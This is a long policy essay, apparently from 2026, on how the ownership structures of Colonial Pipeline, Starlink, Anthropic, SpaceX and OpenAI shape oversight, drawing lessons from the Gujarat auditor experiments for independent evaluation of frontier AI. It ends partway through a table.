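Colonial Pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from Texas to the New York area and carries around 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. In 2021 its owners were Koch Industries, KKR (jointly with South Korea's national pension fund), a Canadian pension manager, an Australian infrastructure investor and an affiliate of Shell. Koch had the largest stake, about 28%, so no single owner could decide everything.

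Different federal agencies oversaw the company's prices, the physical safety of its pipeline and its security. The safety rules were binding, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversaw security, had published voluntary guidelines for pipeline companies. Electricity companies, by contrast, had faced mandatory cybersecurity standards for more than a decade.

The TSA could see very little of how pipeline companies protected their systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that the TSA's pipeline security staff had ranged from 1 to 14 people over the previous years. At least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that the TSA considered most critical had told it that they had no critical facilities. The TSA offered companies cybersecurity reviews, and Colonial postponed its own. Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief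 executive, told Congress that the company had never refused the review but had delayed it because of the pandemic and a move to new offices.

On 7 May 2021 Colonial found that criminals had broken into its business computers and were demanding a ransom. It shut the pipeline down as a precaution and restarted it five days later. Thousands of filling stations in the South-East ran out of fuel in the meantime, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

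Blount defended his decisions to stop the pipeline and to pay about $4.4 million. He said the company could not rule out that the attackers had reached the controls, and did not know how long recovery would take without paying. CNN, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that the company shut the pipeline down because it could not bill its customers. Both reasons could be true. Colonial had not neglected information technology, on which Blount said it had spent more than $200 million in five years.

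Colonial's pipeline earns nothing while it is shut, but that incentive was evidently not enough to prevent the shutdown. The studies of reactors suggest that owners in this position take good care of their equipment. Colonial's incentive may have been too weak, because it lost several days of revenue while most of the cost fell on drivers, airlines and fuel sellers who had no say in its security spending. Alternatively, its managers may have underestimated the danger, as many companies did before 2021, in which case a stronger incentive would not have helped.

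Since 2001, the law has let the TSA issue binding security directives without the usual public consultation when it considers the need immediate. It issued one within three weeks of the attack. The directive required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to the government within twelve hours, appoint someone who could be reached at any time, and compare their practices with guidelines that had until then been voluntary. A second directive in July required specific protective measures and a recovery plan.

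The TSA issued its pipeline security directives quickly, and companies complained that the required measures were too rigid for their equipment. In 2022 the agency rewrote the second directive to set security outcomes and let each company choose how to reach them. It did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024. The directives gave the government information it had lacked, but it is harder to say whether they made pipelines safer, because serious attacks are rare.

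Financial penalties played only a small part. In 2022 the Department of Transportation's pipeline safety agency proposed a penalty of $986,400, less than a quarter of the ransom, alleging in part that Colonial had not planned properly for running and restarting the line by hand. The agency never threatened to close the pipeline, and it is hard to see how it could have, only a year after a closure had affected the whole coast.

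The TSA had reasons for making its pipeline guidelines voluntary, though the choice looks foolish in hindsight. Companies tell an agency more when it can't punish them, and the TSA's few officials could not have inspected every pipeline. In practice, the agency got neither candour from the companies nor inspections of the pipelines.

### Starlink while SpaceX was privately held

SpaceX's Starlink service connects users to the internet through thousands of satellites. SpaceX had no listed shares until June 2026. According to its filings with the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite operators in the United States, Elon Musk held more than three-quarters of the votes, so nobody could outvote him on where the service would work.

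Ukraine came to depend on Starlink within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. A Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk for help on social media, and SpaceX activated the service the same day. Soldiers, hospitals and power companies soon used it. SpaceX donated some of the equipment and service, and the American and Polish governments and others paid for much of the rest. For most of the first year, no contract with the Pentagon specified where the system would work, for what purpose or for how long.

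The FCC's licences deal with radio frequencies, orbits and debris. They did not require SpaceX to keep a foreign army online or to ask anyone before changing its coverage. The American government could see much of what was happening through its own armed forces, but it had no regulator responsible for such decisions.

The best-known dispute is about Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first said that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage near the Crimean coast just as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage had never been on there and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk explained that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and he later also cited American sanctions on Crimea. A refusal is easier to defend than a sudden cut,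 but a private individual still decided overnight whether an ally of the United States could carry out a naval attack, without having to consult any public body.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious episode, citing anonymous sources familiar with it. According to the report, Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region during Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and troops lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate and said it was fully committed to serving Ukraine. No court or inquiry has tested either account. If SpaceX had been required to log and explain changes in coverage, there would be a record to check.

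SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2023 that the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones, which no agreement covered. It was reasonable for a company that provides internet access to civilians to object to becoming part of a weapons system. SpaceX had also asked the Pentagon in September 2022 to take over the cost of the service, so the government was responsible for some of the delay in reaching a formal agreement.

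In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine. According to Isaacson, SpaceX also sold the American military services whose use the government would determine. This moved some decisions from Musk to Washington, but not to Kyiv. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. For the people using the terminals, who controls the service may matter less than their own lack of control over it.

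Governments that paid for Starlink had little leverage because they had no alternative. When Poland's foreign minister said in March 2025 that his country might look for another supplier, Musk replied that "there is no substitute for Starlink".

A licence was more effective in Brazil. In August 2024 a judge of its Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts to cover fines on X, Musk's social network, and ordered internet providers to block X. Starlink at first told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X while its money was frozen. An official of the regulator warned that Starlink could lose its licence, and within days the company complied, though it still called the freeze illegal. Brazil could make this threat because most Brazilians had other ways of getting online, which Ukraine's soldiers lacked. The episode is also troubling, because the court was using one company to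 collect another's debts, and a regulator with that much power over communications can use it against the wrong people.

### What three troubled companies cannot prove

This section includes all three companies because something went wrong or people accused them of wrongdoing, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often private ownership leads to trouble. They also do not show that government ownership or a stock market listing would have prevented it. A state-owned pipeline can also have weak passwords, and Konisky and Teodoro's comparison found that American government-owned utilities broke environmental rules more often than private ones.

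The cases don't isolate the effect of a dominant founder either, because only SpaceX had one. Thames belonged to a group of investment funds and Colonial to five shareholders, and neither company's owners pressed hard enough for repairs or security. Debt, weak rules or the lack of an alternative supplier could explain these failures equally well, and all three were present at Thames.

The water industry itself contains a partial counterexample, since results varied a great deal from one duty to another under the same owners. The EFRA Committee describes drinking water as one of the few parts of the system that work relatively well, and the privately owned companies that supply it are the same ones that spill sewage into rivers. Drinking water has its own specialist inspectorate, and customers quickly notice brown tap water, whereas a spill upstream can go unseen for months. Even at Thames,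 most of the 77 supply failures came from pipes bursting in the heat, which is a different problem from unsafe water.

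## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors

Regulators that have too few inspectors, as the TSA did for pipelines, often make companies hire outside auditors. Accurate audits matter even more where ordinary shareholders cannot replace managers who mislead them.

Researchers can rarely tell from records alone whether auditors are truthful, because the auditors wrote the records. In a field experiment, they change the rules for a randomly chosen group of firms and measure the results themselves. Because the group is random, any large difference between it and the other firms is probably due to the rules rather than to the kind of firm.

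### Auditors who work for the polluter

The most relevant experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit report. The plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year and measures pollution in its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

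*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system on 473 plants, run with the regulator. About half the plants kept the usual system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat fee of about $900. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants, so they could not win business by being lenient. In the second year, the fund paid auditors by accuracy, from $700 for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

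Towards the end, the colleges repeated readings at plants under both systems. The table shows the share of readings for one pollutant, the particles in boiler smoke, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, where it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

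Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more breaches at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the same auditors reporting differently when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant, not from hiring more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the usual one, by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, the legal limit was 30 and the average reading was 191, so a plant could cut this much and still far exceed the limit. Compliance rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The estimated fall in pollution is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of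 roughly 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and a few very dirty plants under the usual system account for part of it.

Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when readings were above ten times the limit. More accurate audits might have changed nothing if the regulator had never punished anyone.

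### What made the auditors more truthful

The researchers tested all the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. They argue that each part needs the others. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors compete for work by being lenient. If auditors are assigned at random but paid too little, they cannot afford to take the measurements. If the fee is higher but nobody repeats the measurements as a check, an auditor can keep the money and invent the numbers, or take a bribe from the plant.

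The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, with no similar jump at the other plants, but the timing of the bonus was not random. Auditors under the usual system also reported more accurately when the colleges had recently rechecked one of their plants. This suggests that rechecking auditors' work helps even when the plant pays them, though Duflo and colleagues describe this evidence as tentative.

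The results are good evidence for stopping firms from choosing and paying their own auditors while also checking the auditors' work. They are much weaker evidence for paying auditors from a central fund and changing nothing else. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its benefits at $7,300, an estimate that relies on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

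### Where inspectors look

Alongside the audit experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists tested whether more visits by government inspectors, who do not depend on plants for their fees, would be a simpler solution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly when they doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

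In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants given extra visits were more than twice as likely as the others to receive a citation for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. Most plants are not extreme polluters, so random visits mostly turn up smaller breaches, which the regulator seldom punishes severely. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost plants in the extra-visit group about half as much as it cost other plants.

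When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. These might get ten inspections a year, while half the plants got fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues calculated that inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times more than the same number of random ones would. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less secure than the finding that the extra visits did little. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Discretion and truthful audits complement each other, because the regulator needs accurate information to target the worst plants.

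Random inspections seem to have worked better in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked at random for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were not picked. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. These figures imply that the average claim became about 18% cheaper, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or firms' survival, although a sample this size could miss a small one.

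Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections much as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor's review, which has the same title as the study, is more cautious and rates the evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors had drawn their random sample, so they chose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors could also skip some of the firms they had drawn. But injuries at the inspected and comparison firms had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

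The contrast with Gujarat may be smaller than it looks. The Californian sample covered only industries with many injuries, so it was already partly targeted before the random draw. In Gujarat, the regulator was already visiting the plants it suspected most, so there was less left to find on an extra random visit. Fixing a hazard that an inspector points out may also cost an employer less than treating waste costs a factory. Federal safety inspectors have gone further in targeting. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a programme that concentrated on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average.

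### Who pays and admits the evaluators of frontier AI

Nobody appears to have run a comparable field trial on AI auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found little evidence from any industry on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and declined to recommend one. Philanthropy and the developers themselves pay for most outside evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, concluded that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's usual system. The choice of auditor will matter more under laws such as the one in Illinois that requires yearly audits from 2028.

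*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that all participating developers contribute to a pooled fund, so that none pays its own evaluators. Because financial independence alone is not enough, the paper also cites NASA's practice of having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check safety-critical software. The Gujarat results also suggest that a pooled fund would be insufficient, since it would copy only one part of the reforms tested there. A developer that could still pick its evaluator from an approved list could pick a lenient one.

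Developers can also pressure evaluators by controlling access, which the factories could not do. A Gujarat auditor could sample the waste water at the plant's outlet with little further help. Someone testing an unreleased AI model needs the developer to provide access, and often documents and special versions of the model as well. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually get a few weeks at most, and may feel pressure to soften their findings so that the developer will invite them back. Central payment would not remove this pressure unless a law or contract also guaranteed access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine an assessment, and suggests rotating evaluators to reduce the risk of capture.

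*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent study of evaluators' independence, used documents rather than an experiment. It examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access were never more than partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence. In one of the joint tests, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model itself.

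### Disputed measurements and rare failures

Repeat checks work only if two honest people measuring the same thing get similar answers. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures, typically about ten days apart. AI evaluators differ in their methods and in what they count as dangerous, and the developer may change the model during the test. Scores can also depend heavily on the software that gives a model its task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of truthfulness fell by 24.7 percentage points under one software setup, while two others changed its overall results on the study's tests by only one or two points. A gap between an evaluator's result and a repeat check might therefore reflect different software rather than dishonesty. A bonus for matching the repeat check could then teach evaluators to copy the checker's methods,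 including any mistakes.

Keeping test questions secret might have some of the same effect as an unannounced inspection, because a developer cannot train its model on questions it has not seen. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, using a simulated market in which AI models made decisions for developers, funders and a regulator. Secret questions brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further away on a few. Dave and colleagues intend the simulation to suggest hypotheses, not to predict what real companies would do.

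There are too few developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them, but a regulator can still check results at random, because each developer makes many claims about its models. Suppose an auditor has falsified ten results. If a second evaluator repeats a random fifth of all the auditor's results, there is only about an 11% chance that it misses all ten. With so few developers, a regulator can also inspect every company and use its discretion to decide which models and safeguards to examine most closely.

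Random checks are much less useful when one result matters more than all the others. An auditor who falsifies one result has an 80% chance of escaping the same check, and that result might be the one on whether a model can help build a weapon. The trials measured average pollution and ordinary injuries, and neither is a good guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe. The worst polluters in Gujarat improved most, which is encouraging, but they did so because the regulator already punished extreme breaches severely and could recognise one from a reading. For the few claims on which a disaster might depend, a second team should repeat every test instead of a sample. That would need more qualified people than the field now has. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

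## What the owners of frontier developers can and cannot decide

An auditor who finds a fault in a model needs someone at the company with the power to act on it. That is usually the board of directors, so it matters who elects the directors, who can dismiss them and what the company has promised to lenders and suppliers. A company's prospectus describes these arrangements and is good evidence of who holds which powers, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

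### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
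| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, and their job is to keep it to its public purpose. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders decide that vote through their Class F share. Public investors therefore cannot elect any director whom both the Trust and the founders oppose.

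Founders of listed companies more often hold shares with ten votes each, and their power falls as they sell. By contrast, Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if Anthropic issues new Class A shares, the weight of the Class F share rises to keep it at 50.1%. Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when a business partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, but this cannot end the founders' majority, for the same reason.

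Dario Amodei controls the Class F share jointly with the six other founders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the Class A holders' vote, provided enough of them took part. Ordinary shareholders may therefore have real influence when the founders are divided.

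### How much of the company the founders own

Reports of the founders' combined stake range from about 10% to 22%, mostly because they differ in what they count as the whole company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings after the offering, totaling about 1.67 billion shares, including a small number of options and stock awards. At the offer price of $83, The Tech Portal valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion based on the shares that already existed and $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts new shares that people have a right to receive. Dividing by the price gives roughly 13 billion and 18 billion shares.

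| Founders' shares as a percentage of | Combined stake |
| --- | --- |
| Class A shares | About 22% |
| All existing shares with a claim on profits | About 13% |
| All such shares, fully diluted | About 9% |

The 22% figure leaves out the business partners' Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A. It is the right figure for calculating the founders' votes. Their Class A shares carry about 11% of general votes, which brings their total to about 61% when they vote together. For the founders' share of future profits, 9% is the better figure. It is consistent with the estimate of 1.3% each that Sloan takes from Bloomberg's wealth index in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*.

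With a 9% stake, the founders bear about nine cents of each dollar of profit that their decisions cost the company, close to the 10% case in Bebchuk and colleagues' calculation. They still have a lot of money at stake. Sloan puts each founder's fortune at about $24 billion after the first day of trading. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, but they can revoke the pledge. If they keep it, their stake will fall to about 2% of the company.

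### Who can overrule the Trust

The Trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei as chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, or replace those who refused. Since it chooses four of the seven directors, it could in principle build a majority for this without any founder's agreement.

The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. Making this possible is the main purpose of the Class E shares, whose votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. Investors had more of this power under an earlier version of the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

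Employees are a sensible choice for this role in some ways, because they know more about the models than any outside investor. Giving more votes to those who have pledged more shares also reduces the influence of people who mainly want to get rich, though people who have pledged shares to charity still want the price to rise. But employees may side with the managers they work for. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within five days after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Anthropic's trustees could expect similar pressure if they moved against a popular chief executive.

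The Trust may also be poorly suited to judging models. Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not a safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the Trust's chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Trustees could hire experts, but they would still depend on the company for most of their information about an unreleased model.

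The founders therefore control Anthropic for most practical purposes, so long as they agree with one another and keep the staff on their side, though the Trust can make it much harder for them to act against its wishes. Nasdaq's rules define control more narrowly, by who elects most of the board, and under that test the Trust makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Anthropic uses the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the founders, on the committee that handles nominations and governance, work that would otherwise be reserved for independent directors.

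### What ends the founders' control

According to Sloan, the founders keep the Class F votes as long as they together hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they owned when Anthropic listed. That would be about 33 million shares, or roughly 0.2% of the company, worth $3.3 billion at the first day's closing price. They could give away the promised 80% and sell most of the rest without losing control.

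Libnanews describes a different condition in the final prospectus. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The two accounts may be consistent, because a founder's eligibility could depend on owning enough shares. In September, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported a plan that combined both conditions by requiring three of the seven founders to keep a minimum number of shares. Under either account, four founders could leave and the other three would still control the general vote.

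If founder control ended, shareholders still could not change the board quickly. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, and the Trust would keep its right to appoint the majority. The Class E shares would disappear along with the Class F share, according to thezvi, so employees could no longer help overrule the Trust. If the Class T share also ended, the company's public benefit purpose would still bind the directors.

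### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). It also warns that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities.

A shareholder who has read the warning will find it harder to complain later that Anthropic put safety before profit. But the warning does not commit the company to any particular act of caution. Lawyers write risk warnings to protect a company against lawsuits, and the same document includes warnings about many things that nobody at Anthropic intends to do.

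Other parts of the prospectus suggest the opposite. thezvi takes Anthropic to be saying in it that the company will not slow down on its own and will lose to rivals if it fails to automate the development of its models. thezvi also thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety. This is one reader's judgement, and some optimism is normal in a document meant to sell shares. Still, an investor who bought shares because of this prospectus could fairly expect Anthropic to keep up with its competitors.

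The board has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in Donald Trump's first White House. Narasimhan has useful experience running a business that cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it, but neither man has a background in AI research.

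### Why purchase commitments make a pause expensive

Suppliers and lessors, as well as shareholders, can make caution costly for a developer. In the 2 November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports a later total of $900.9 billion, with much of the spending extending to 2045.

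Earlier reports gave much lower totals because they used older documents or counted different contracts. The most detailed breakdown comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, when the total was at least $518 billion. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, about 80% of that sum was for commitments that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the computing.

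| Supplier | Amount | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely impossible to cancel |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall in its spending |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall in its spending |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Ends early only if Microsoft breaks the contract and does not put it right |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |

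The first four amounts total $413.7 billion, almost exactly the 80%. The agreement with xAI shows that a developer can sometimes buy computing without giving up the option to stop.

In a hypothetical example, a developer earns $100 a year and spends $70 on computing. It holds back a model for safety reasons, which halves its revenue. If its computing contract lets it halve that bill too, it still makes a profit of $15. If the contract fixes the bill at $70, it loses $20. The model is equally dangerous in both cases and shareholders have not voted in either, but managers with the fixed contract have a much stronger reason to decide that the model is safe enough.

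Some of Anthropic's financing adds to this pressure. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune article, reports that Anthropic may pay part of its lease bill to Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes that can be converted into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would cost about $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, receiving $1.18 of shares for each dollar of debt. A pause that reduced revenue enough would therefore transfer part of the company from its shareholders to Broadcom.

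Suppliers can influence a developer without having votes. Amazon's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 12%, and Amazon has no vote, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, according to Mint's *Explained*. But Amazon also rents computing power to Anthropic, lends it money and sells its models to other companies. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Thames Water's lenders gained similar influence over that company without owning shares in it.

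Anthropic's cash reduces this pressure, though. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected its share sales to bring in about $84.6 billion after fees. Together these would cover the payments due in the first year about three times over, even if customers paid nothing. But the payments will grow, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the equipment. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the same money would cover about two years of those payments.

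The cost of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool. In the first half of 2026 it used less than a third of that pool, by cost, to serve customers, and it says customers wanted more than it could supply. If it stopped training a new model, it could use many of the freed chips to sell more of its existing models, and a short pause might even raise its revenue for a while. Withdrawing a model from sale would cost much more, and so would a training pause long enough for customers to move to better models elsewhere, which by Epoch's figures could be months.

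Suppliers may also prefer to be flexible, as Thames Water's lenders were, because a supplier that forced Anthropic into bankruptcy would lose one of its largest customers. But Anthropic would have to give them something in return for more time, and its revenue would probably already be falling when it asked.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

Elon Musk controls SpaceX with 82% of the votes, which he owes to shares that carry ten votes each. If everyone else held one-vote shares, someone with ten-vote shares would need to own only one-eleventh of the company, or about 9%, to have half the votes. Musk has no trust above him and no equal partners who could outvote him. The Straits Times contrasts this with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven executives. But those executives have worked together for years, so they may not check one another much.

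SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas law has let a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX sold its shares at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, so 3% would be about $53 billion, more than all but the largest funds could hold. Texas also lets companies based there refuse proposals from anyone who owns less than $1 million of stock or 3% of the company, whichever is smaller. A 3% threshold for lawsuits excludes almost everyone with a serious claim. Supporters of these laws say they stop people with a handful of shares from bringing nuisance claims, which do happen.

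A charity holds the deciding votes at OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all the corporation's directors and can remove them. As with Anthropic's Trust, this power comes from a special class of shares, not from the size of the stake.

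OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept this plan, because they supervise charities in the states where it is registered and based. Both agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

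OpenAI's commitment is worded more strictly than anything in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic's directors must balance safety against returns, while OpenAI's must leave returns out of the decision. Two public officials also have a direct interest in whether OpenAI keeps its commitment. One of them, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, sued the company in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

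The weak point is the overlap between the boards. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the corporation, so they were largely supervising themselves. The undertakings gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, who were not on the corporation's board. Two independent directors can question the others but cannot outvote them. The events of 2023 are another reason for doubt. OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. People with no votes were able to reverse it because they could withhold money or leave for another company.

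### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a Delaware public benefit corporation's shares can sue its directors for failing to balance its purpose against the other interests. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

Going public therefore made Anthropic's purpose far easier to enforce. A 2% stake was worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of its May funding round. On the evening of its first trading day, anyone with about 20,600 shares met the $2 million threshold, and several smaller investors could have reached it together. OpenAI is still unlisted, so the 2% rule applies in full. A 2% stake in OpenAI was worth about $10 billion at the value of roughly $500 billion that it used in its restructuring.

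Shareholders would find such a case difficult to win. A decision satisfies the statute if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Directors who seriously discussed safety before a release would almost always meet that test. Those who fail it will rarely have to pay damages unless they had a conflict of interest, so a shareholder could usually hope only for an order to stop or reconsider. An investor could also use the same right to complain that the board had been too cautious, because shareholders' financial interests are part of what the board must balance.

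The controllers could in theory remove the public benefit purpose. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote to abandon public benefit status, but since 2020 it has required only a board proposal and a simple majority of the votes, unless the company's charter requires more. At Anthropic the founders could supply the majority, but the board, where the Trust elects four of seven directors, would first have to propose the change. xAI gave up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission.

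### What shareholders' votes on AI would have changed

Alphabet and Meta have been publicly listed long enough to have a record of ordinary shareholders' unsuccessful requests. In 2024 Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, asked both companies to report every year on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. The proposal failed at both, with about 17% of the votes at Meta and 18% at Alphabet.

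Those totals include the founders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin had about 51% of Alphabet's. The estimates below assume all three voted against the proposals. Estimated support among other shareholders depends on their turnout, because the founders' share of the votes cast is larger when fewer others vote.

| Company | Total support | Support without the founders, if all others voted | If a quarter of the others did not vote |
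| --- | --- | --- | --- |
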